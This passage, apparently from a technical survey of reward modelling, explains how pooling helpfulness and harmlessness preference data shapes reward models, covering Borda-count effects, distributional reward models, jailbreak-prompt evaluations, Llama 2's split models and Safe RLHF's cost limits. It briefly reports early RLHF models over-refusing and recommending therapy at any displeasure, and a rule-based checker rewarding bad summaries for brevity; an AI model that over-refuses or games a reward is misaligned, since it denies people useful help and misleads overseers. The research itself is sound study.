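With equal numbers from each group, the model predicts that a labeller would choose A 55% of the time. This prediction is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but badly wrong for each group. The score gap is also smaller than 0.41, the average of the two groups' separate gaps, because pooling averages the choice rates rather than the scores.

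A gap of 0.20 would also result if both groups were nearly indifferent and each chose A 55% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap, so a developer reading the scores can't tell whether annotators were nearly indifferent or had opposing preferences.

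Real models may not reliably shrink the score gap when annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on every annotator's label from two datasets with several labels per pair. On held-out pairs where annotators disagreed, the models predicted gaps similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed. The formula assumes that a network can recognise a new pair as contentious, which it must do to score it as one.

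### Dataset size as a weight on values

The rows of the table differ only in how many labels each source supplied. A loses its lead once helpfulness supplies less than three sevenths of the labels, about 43%. Dataset size therefore acts as a weight on values, and a developer who pools whole datasets sets that weight without stating it. HH-RLHF's helpfulness and red-teaming collections are in a ratio of about 73 to 27, and the gap would be 0.90 if this pair's labels came from them in those proportions. SHP has nearly nine times as many pairs as the red-teaming collection, so Reddit's voters would mostly decide the result wherever the two covered the same kind of pair. Sources with noisier labels have less influence per label because their preference rates are closer to 50%.

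A large enough majority can settle the whole ranking. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove this for T items that several groups rank, each in its own fixed order. Take every pair of items that the groups order differently, count how many items the largest group places between the two, and let N be the smallest such count. The pooled model reproduces that group's order exactly if its share of the labels exceeds

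(T − 1) / (N + T).

With two items, the threshold for complete domination is a simple majority. With 100 items, it is 66% if the group always ranks at least 49 others between the two disputed items, but 99% if it ranks some disputed pair next to each other. Complete domination is therefore hard when the groups disagree about items the dominant group ranks close together, and fairly easy when they disagree only about items it ranks far apart.

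Lin and Brown tested the effect on simulated movement tasks in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. In one task the majority preferred a target speed of 0 to a speed of 5, and the learned reward overrated slow movement. The evidence for language models is indirect. Lin and Brown also prove that if every group strongly prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, the pooled model does too, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to score each item independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a model with one trainable output layer on fixed features can rank two responses in the opposite order even when all its annotators agree.

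### When the sources share no prompts

The open datasets rarely share pairs, so a network trained on both halves of HH-RLHF may receive no contradictory labels. It can rank answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness and answers to provocations by harmlessness, because the prompt implicitly indicates which criterion applies. The responses can also reveal the source dataset, since Reddit comments look different from chatbot answers.

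In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that models they trained on the combined HH-RLHF labels identified the type of prompt and applied the matching criterion. On prompts like those in the training data, such a pooled model could do about as well as two separate models.

The log-odds formula still holds, except that w becomes the share of source 1's labels among prompts that the network can't distinguish from the given one. This share is close to 1 for a recipe request, close to 0 for a question about robbing a bank, and somewhere in between for the man with the noisy rooster. If w is 0.6 for his question and the win rates are those in the table, the model scores the dark box 0.49 higher than the refusal. If he words the question more angrily and w drops to 0.3, the refusal scores 0.36 higher, so his wording determines which criterion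 applies.

Without overlap between the prompts labelled for helpfulness and those labelled for harmlessness, the data don't fully determine which criterion a reward model should apply to a new prompt. One model might apply harmlessness to a prompt because it concerns a crime, and another because it sounds like a provocation. The two could agree on every training pair and still disagree about a burglary question phrased as a polite request for help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use helpfulness and harmlessness labellers as their example of missing overlap. When they broke the link between prompt and criterion, models trained without overlap did little better than chance.

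A weaker correlation between criteria also lowers accuracy when they conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relabelled UltraFeedback pairs with a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. On test pairs where the two ratings favoured different responses, accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated ratings and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On pairs like the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as published is 0.63.

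### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input. In a pooled dataset, the criterion and the annotator's identity are both hidden context. Their main theorem covers the case where annotators compare many responses to one prompt.

The log-odds rule is exact for a single pair, but it can't always hold for several pairs at once. Suppose labellers compare three responses to a risky request: a full answer, a partial answer with a warning, and a refusal. Helpfulness labellers, who supply 60% of the labels, prefer the full answer to the partial one and the partial one to the refusal. Harmlessness labellers supply the other 40% and put the full answer last, with three quarters of them preferring the partial answer to the refusal and one quarter the reverse. The full answer then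 beats each rival 60% of the time, and the partial answer beats the refusal 90% of the time. (The win rates come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues; the three responses are invented.)

The log-odds of these rates are 0.41 for the full answer over the partial one, 2.20 for the partial answer over the refusal, and 0.41 for the full answer over the refusal. No three scores can produce all of these gaps, because the first two add up to about 2.6 and the third is only 0.41. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model.

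Training settles on a compromise. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for the score of each response a gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a over c),

where the sums run over its rivals c. Each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, the model ranks responses by how often they win on average. That average is the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda.

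If each response counts as tying with itself, the partial answer has an average win rate of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60, the full answer 0.57 and the refusal 0.33. With the refusal's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for the partial answer and 1.03 for the full one. The model therefore ranks the partial answer first and predicts that the full answer would beat it 46% of the time, although the full answer wins 60% of their labeled comparisons.

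The full answer wins under other rules. The Copeland rule counts majority wins, and the full answer beats each rival by a majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers who reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label before training get Copeland's ranking instead of Borda's, so the same votes would put the full answer first. The full answer may also have the highest average value. In the original proof, it is worth 10 to the 60% who like it and nothing to the rest, for an average of 6, while the partial answer averages 2.8 and the refusal 2.

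Borda's choice isn't obviously worse. A developer worried about risky requests might welcome the partial answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. The usual complaint is that it favours bland responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda count picks medium, though long and short both have a higher average value.

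The rule's dependence on which responses happen to be in the data is harder to defend. In the example with the risky request, the full answer ranks first when refusals make up less than a quarter of the responses drawn for comparison, even if no labeller's preferences change. In a case that Shirali and colleagues construct, raising one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data doesn't prevent this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best Bradley-Terry model depends on the sampling whenever no such model fits the preferences exactly. The choice of language model used to write the responses therefore acts as a second unstated weight, alongside dataset size.

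A developer who wants to rank responses by average value can't do so from comparisons alone. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to every labeller. An answer worth 3 to half the labellers and −1 to the other half has an average value of 1, while an answer worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half has an average value of −1. Labellers split evenly when comparing either answer with the refusal, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart from those labels. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains a language model on the pairs themselves, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that it leads to the same result as RLHF when preferences differ.

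The Borda theorem describes an ideal case in which the win rate for every pair is known and each response can take any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and average value give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response's value. Pooled criteria are unlikely to meet that condition, because switching from helpfulness to harmlessness changes the value of a burglary guide far more than the value of a refusal.

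### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement has somewhere to go. They call this distributional preference learning, or DPL. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

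where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, the categorical version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, and A's chance of winning is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, with ties counting half. In both versions training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. The spread is meant to capture hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it should persist however many labels there are.

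They tested DPL on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Because the prompts revealed the criterion, they first had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original worker's criterion, it agreed with the worker's label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

The main test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one of which asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each pair, the test checked whether the reward model scored the response that complied above the safe one.

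| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

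DPL models did worse than the standard pooled model when they ranked responses by mean score. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1% quantile of the distribution, the score the model expects a response to fall below 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, that is μ − 2.33s. For example, a jailbroken response with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 would have a quantile of −1.33, so it would rank below a safe response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, whose quantile would be −0.20.

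The categorical model gave the stronger result, cutting failures from 47 to 25, a difference of nearly three standard errors if the two counts are treated as independent. The model with a mean and spread cut them from 47 to 38, which could easily be chance. Both risk-averse models lost about two points of helpfulness accuracy against the standard pooled model. Scoring by the quantile also lowers the score of any response that divides the labellers, including a good answer to a sensitive medical question, and a jailbreak test can't measure that effect.

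Siththaranjan and colleagues also use DPL to detect hidden context. They compute r², the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread. A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something outside the input. For the version of DPL with a mean and spread, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, r² was lowest on the combined labels, but the loss doesn't fully determine it. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding the same amount to all of DPL's means for one prompt doesn't affect the loss, but it would change the variance of the means across prompts and therefore r².

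### Replies and extensions

When Zhang and colleagues tested the version with a mean and spread on their two datasets, it predicted preferences with only 53.3% and 57.4% accuracy, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. It was somewhat better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed, with AUCs of 0.549 and 0.573 compared with 0.458 and 0.482. Their own distributional model, which used a different training loss, matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and raised those AUCs to 0.615 and 0.582, still not far above guessing. Most of the disagreements they examined were about things like length, format and unclear prompts, which may be harder to predict than a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

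Fang and colleagues identify a more basic problem. If every mean and every spread doubles, the predicted probabilities stay the same, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. This doesn't affect ranking the responses to one prompt by a quantile, because doubling both numbers leaves the order unchanged. In their experiments, however, the mean and the spread were also strongly correlated, which suggests that the spread added little information beyond the mean.

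They propose adding two coarse labels to each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar, and prove that these labels determine both numbers. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for a model with a mean and spread but no extra labels, and 78.4% to 82.1% with the extra labels. Those labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, so part of the gain may reflect information from that outside scorer. The labels also add another labelling convention to the pooled data.

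A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps that disagree sharply. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. On data with several human labels, its predictions had multiple peaks more often where the annotators disagreed more.

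## The case for pooling everything into one score

A developer can accept all of this and still pool, because two conventions seldom judge the same kind of prompt in the open datasets. Compromise scores and Borda counts matter where they do.

### Why one score might be enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF can infer the criterion from the prompt, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. If it does so reliably, it can replace several specialised models, and the developer never has to choose which one to use.

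Pooling also supplies more data. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues summarise their results with a rough formula,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. By this formula, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as making the model about 4.4 times larger. A small developer may be unable to afford the larger model but can download the data for nothing. The formula describes more data of one kind, though, so anyone who uses it to defend pooling has to assume that another group's labels are worth nearly as much.

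Variety among users may also help. *WildReward* (2026), a study of reward models trained on people's interactions with chatbots, compares datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on data from more users did consistently better.

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used for a family of NVIDIA language models. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

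A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness models has to combine their scores before this step. Suppose a full answer to a risky request scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 1.5. Adding the scores favours the full answer, by 1 to 0.5. Counting harmlessness twice favours the refusal, by 2 to 0. Separate models therefore still require a choice of weights, but the developer can make it openly, whereas with pooling the sizes of the datasets determine the weights.

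### Anthropic's mixture experiment

Bai and colleagues tested how much the proportions in the pool matter. Because they had 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, they limited every training set to 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested them on both kinds of comparison.

Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on red-teaming comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind. A model trained only on red-teaming comparisons has probably learned that declining beats engaging, but in the helpfulness data the engaging answer usually wins. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same effect on a different test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their model trained only on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters on 41.9%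 of about 16,000 comparisons, about 20 standard errors below chance. An unlucky initialization of the output layer can lower agreement by a few points, but is unlikely to lower it by eight.

The effect may depend on the lack of overlap. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their harmlessness model on labels that covered some ordinary requests, and it did about as well as guessing on the helpfulness test. A model trained on harmlessness labels for requests such as recipes should be less likely to score refusals higher everywhere.

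In the larger models, including a small share of the missing kind of comparison recovered most of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy over the two tests rose steeply as the mix moved away from either end of the range and stayed nearly flat in between. A 10% share is only 4,200 comparisons. The smaller models' accuracy rose more gradually to a distinct peak in the middle. The fixed total puts pooling at a disadvantage, because every harmlessness comparison replaces a helpfulness one. By the formula above, cutting the helpfulness comparisons from 42,000 to 21,000 would lower accuracy by up to a point even if the two standards never conflicted.

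In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues changed how much each kind counted in the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss,

with λ at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy over the two tests was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1.

Most of their experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. If this one did too, harmlessness supplied 31% of the total weight at λ = 1 and 82% at λ = 10, and the two halves balanced at about λ = 2.2. The better settings therefore gave the halves roughly equal weight, as does the average over the two tests. λ would make no difference if every prompt revealed its criterion and the network had capacity to spare, because no kind of prompt would carry both sorts of label. The small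 model's loss suggests it failed to distinguish the two kinds of prompt or couldn't fit both standards, while the largest model nearly reached the ideal.

Other skills seem easier to combine. Bai and colleagues rewrote OpenAI's summary comparisons as conversations in which a person asks for a summary of an article, and trained models on these and HH-RLHF. The large models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual.

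Supporters of pooling can point to the flat curves, which show that a 52-billion-parameter model learns both standards from almost any mixture, with slight underconfidence as a side effect. Those who prefer separate models can cite the scores below chance as proof that the standards are opposed. They can add that the tests were easy in one respect, since each test prompt came from one of the two collections and a model could do well by matching the prompt to its collection.

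That objection is sound. The experiments show that a large network can store two standards, but they don't show what it does when both apply to the same prompt, like the one about the rooster. The log-odds formula predicts that the mixture still matters for such prompts, however large the network is.

One test did use prompts from outside the two collections. The pooled model picked the better response in 86% of a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another group had reported a human average of 75% on these comparisons. The model's three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, it chose a fluent account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over an answer that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected the workers to check many facts.

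The weighting problem returned during reinforcement learning. Early models trained on the pooled score overdid harmlessness, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that refusing is easy to learn and already earns nearly the highest harmlessness scores, while helpfulness leaves more room for improvement. They partly solved the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts, which meant setting a weight by hand even though they had a single score. Their final models were much harder to provoke than models trained only for helpfulness, though workers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only models.

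### UltraRM

Cui and colleagues pooled sources with very different conventions but left out harmlessness. They trained their reward model, UltraRM, from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback, 198,556 from SHP, 118,263 from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 92,858 from OpenAI's summary comparisons. They chose the summaries for their long prompts and HH-RLHF for its multi-turn conversations.

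Averaging GPT-4's marks gave each UltraFeedback pair a winner, and Cui and colleagues also kept some information about the size of the win by adding a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin, m, is the difference between the two responses' marks, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A larger margin trains the model to score the responses further apart. Where a dataset records only the winner, as Anthropic's does, m is zero. The pooled score therefore reflects how strongly GPT-4 preferred a response, but for paid workers it reflects only which response they chose.

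To find out what the other sources added, Cui and colleagues trained a second model on UltraFeedback alone.

| Human comparisons used as the test | UltraFeedback alone | Whole pool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% | 4.3 |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | 7.2 |
| SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | 5.3 |
| WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | 0.1 |

Pooling did no harm on any test, which counts in its favour because Reddit votes and GPT-4 ratings are so different. But the three large gains came on sources that had been added to the training pool. On WebGPT, the only source that neither model had trained on, adding 410,000 pairs raised accuracy by a tenth of a point, well within sampling error. Cui and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback already transferring well. It also means that UltraRM learned the extra sources' own conventions and little that was useful elsewhere. The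 comparison also omits models trained only on the source they are tested on, and one trained only on SHP might beat UltraRM's 73.7% on Reddit votes.

Using UltraRM to pick the best of 16 responses raised a chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. However, GPT-4 judged those contests and had also supplied 45% of UltraRM's training labels. Human judges later evaluated a version of the chatbot that Cui and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Its average win rate over three benchmarks was 64.3% with human judges and 67.3% with GPT-4, but on one benchmark the rates were 46.3% and 61.0%.

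### Pooled models since 2025

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of pooling. They trained one reward model on each of 39 popular open datasets and mixtures, trained another on everything combined, and scored every model on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. The benchmarks include the Arena votes; JudgeBench, which tests for correct answers; and RMB, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness.

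| Training data | Average of seven | Arena votes | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything combined | 68.9 | 65.5 | 73.7 | 64.0 |
| Best existing mixture (for the OLMo 2 models) | 69.4 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| RLHFlow mixture with safety pairs | 68.9 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow mixture without them | 66.2 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
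| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming | 44.8 | 41.9 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Only two of the 39 datasets beat the full pool, so pooling everything would usually have beaten picking one dataset at random. But the full pool scored only 0.1 points higher than UltraFeedback, which is a small part of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding more preference pairs doesn't by itself improve a reward model. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data produced almost no gain.

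The two RLHFlow mixtures come close to a direct test of mixing safety with helpfulness. If they differ only in the safety pairs, those pairs raised the average by 2.7 points and agreement with Arena's voters by 0.4. Most of the gain came on benchmarks that include safety questions. The JudgeBench score fell by 2.1 points, so the safety pairs may have made the model somewhat worse at judging correctness.

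Liu and colleagues then trained their own models to give a single score, using the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The best evidence that one score can serve both criteria comes from RMB, where the model was about equally accurate at picking the best of several responses for helpfulness (82.3%) and harmlessness (82.8%).

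It isn't evidence for pooling unfiltered labels, however. People and language models had first checked the labels against common guidelines, and pairs were kept or dropped according to those guidelines or a model trained on the results. Language models had also classed about three quarters of a sample of the pairs as objective. Most criteria favour the same response in such pairs, for example when only one of two answers to a coding question works. Liu and colleagues report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, the reward models tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. They published no figures because they considered these experiments too preliminary.

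The Nemotron-Cascade reward model avoids most of the conflict by drawing on similar sources. Wang and colleagues trained it on 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3. NVIDIA commissioned both datasets, and the second has no unsafe prompts. The researchers made the remaining pairs themselves, taking the preferred response from a weaker language model and the rejected one from a stronger model that had answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 90.5% with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to 93.9% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Because the sources are similar, these results are weak evidence on whether size would also help a model reconcile the preferences of HelpSteer's annotators and Anthropic's red-teamers.

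Even so, the single score conflicted with another standard during reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. Its score on IFEval, which checks by rule whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two sets of prompts and to a reward model that puts qualities people like ahead of strict obedience. They added a separate training stage with a rule-based checker. The checker alone caused the opposite problem, since a badly written summary could earn full reward by staying under 300 words.

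They had also not used the reward model for mathematics or competitive programming, which have automatic checkers. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, performance on a mathematics competition fell by 2%. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data sometimes made training collapse. They therefore used the single score only for prompts like those in its training data, and used other rewards elsewhere.

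Several developers still mixed safety pairs with other kinds in 2026. The training data for *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) included 9,371 safety pairs derived from HH-RLHF, 6,709 from the WildGuard safety dataset and 8,000 pairs about code. In *WildReward*, removing the step that validated refusals in the training data made the reward model significantly worse. With that step, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% on benchmark questions where refusing is right but 72.0% on those where answering is right, a gap that one overall safety score would have hidden.

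*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its evaluation before giving a preference. Its training data came from four public sources covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. A large language model judged every pair by criteria suited to the task, and the researchers discarded the pairs where its preference contradicted the original label. Because the same judge agreed with the labels on all 109,000 remaining pairs, much of the label conflict was gone before training began.

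In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a filter. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 45,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, on 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together. With every pair counting equally, the mixture did better than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the human votes alone, though it had more than three times as many pairs. Bai and colleagues' results predict that pooling will hurt models this small the most. The main defence of pooling also doesn't apply here, because the human and Gemini labels covered prompts from the same website. The model had no way to tell from a prompt which judge had labelled it, and neither would a larger one.

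## The case for separate helpfulness and safety models

A developer can avoid a blended score by training one reward model on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels. Each model then learns one criterion, and the developer decides afterwards how to combine their scores.

Supporters of this design have two further arguments, which would hold even if one network could learn both criteria perfectly. The first is that helpfulness is a goal, so a more helpful answer is better, other things being equal, while safety is closer to a limit. A harmless recipe gains nothing from becoming more harmless, and good prose doesn't make a burglary guide acceptable. Averaging treats both criteria as goals, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The second is that separate scores make the trade-off easier to change later. Bai and colleagues had to train a new pooled model for every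 weight they gave harmlessness, whereas a developer with two models can change the combining rule and rerun only the reinforcement learning.

### Where a limit and a weighted sum disagree

In a hypothetical prompt, a man writes that his brother-in-law borrowed his car in March and no longer answers the phone. The car is parked two streets away, and the man asks how to take it back without a key. A reward model scores three responses for helpfulness, and a cost model scores them for harm. A response with a cost above zero counts as harmful.

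| Response | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.5 × cost | Reward − cost | Reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to start a car without its key | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Drafts a stern letter and explains how to involve the police | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Refuses | −2 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

A rule that rejects every response with a positive cost and then takes the highest reward chooses the letter, but a weighted sum of reward and cost never does. It chooses the hot-wiring instructions if the weight on cost is below 4/3 and the refusal if the weight is above 4/3. The higher weight favors the refusal because it is three points safer than the letter, even though the letter was already safe. On a graph of reward against cost, the letter lies below the straight line between the other two responses, and no weighted sum can pick a point below such a line.

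### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for the chat versions of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses, following one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety. For safety pairs, they also recorded whether each response was safe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of these pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

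Meta trained its separate helpfulness and safety models on different mixtures of both kinds of data. The safety model's training data was 90% Meta's own safety pairs and HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, and 10% helpfulness pairs. Including the helpfulness pairs especially improved accuracy when both responses were safe, presumably because something other than safety decides those comparisons. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety pairs and open datasets. Both losses could also include a margin for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner.

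| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, where the winner was "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Same, where the winner was "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| SHP | 80.0% | 65.2% |

The safety model does badly on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model comes within two points of it on Meta's safety pairs. Specialising helps more clearly on the pairs with an obvious winner, where the safety model's error rate is 5.7% and the helpfulness model's is 10.1%. Meta attributes the results to the tension between the two criteria and argues that a single model would also have to learn to recognise adversarial prompts. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a balanced mixture of all the data,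 so it can't show how much worse a pooled model would have done.

For reinforcement learning, Meta combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, with a rule:

- if the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score;
- otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

The rule uses either the safety score or the helpfulness score as the reward and never averages them. One of Meta's examples, an answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.21 if the prompt were tagged for safety and 0.98 if it were not. The software then reverses the sigmoid that limited the scores to between 0 and 1, and rescales the results before training.

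The tag matters because the 0.15 threshold alone catches only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test pairs, though 89% of the responses it catches are unsafe. On untagged prompts, the rule can also rank a response that fails the safety threshold higher than a safe but useless one. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05. On tagged prompts, helpfulness counts only through whatever the safety model learned from the helpfulness pairs that made up 10% of its training data.

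### Safe RLHF: annotation and the cost model

*Safe RLHF*, a paper from Peking University, turned the idea of a limit into a training method. Annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then compare two responses to the same prompt on helpfulness and, independently, on harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a well-organised plan ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, and the plan is also labelled "harmful".

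The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons, in which the "winner" w is the more harmful response and l is the other. Its loss on one pair is

loss = −ln σ(C(w) − C(l)) − ln σ(s_w C(w)) − ln σ(s_l C(l)),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is Bradley-Terry's and orders the two responses. The other two terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

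Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and a limit on them is useless without one. Suppose w is harmful and l is harmless, with costs of 1.5 and −0.5. The comparison term of the loss is 0.13 and the sign terms for w and l are 0.20 and 0.47, for a total of 0.80. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13, but l now has a cost of 2.5 and looks harmful, so its sign term rises to 2.58 and the total to 2.72. The researchers interpret the sign terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe.

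Comparisons alone could not locate the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses. In 82% of Meta's safety pairs, both responses were on the same side of it, so a model couldn't learn from the ranking whether either was acceptable. Safety labels alone aren't enough either. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using the full loss.

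### Safe RLHF: the limit and its multiplier

The researchers wanted a language model that earns the highest possible reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every response, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first of three training rounds and at most −3 in the other two.

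To enforce the limit they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets the price of cost relative to reward. The language model trains on (R − λC) / (1 + λ), and λ changes during training:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (E[C] + d).

The software estimates E[C] from a moving average of recent costs. In the second round, λ started at 0.5 with a step size α of 0.04. If the average cost were −1, it would exceed the limit of −3 by 2, and λ would rise to about 0.52. If the average cost were −4, it would be below the limit, and λ would fall to about 0.49. The penalty grows while the model is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough.

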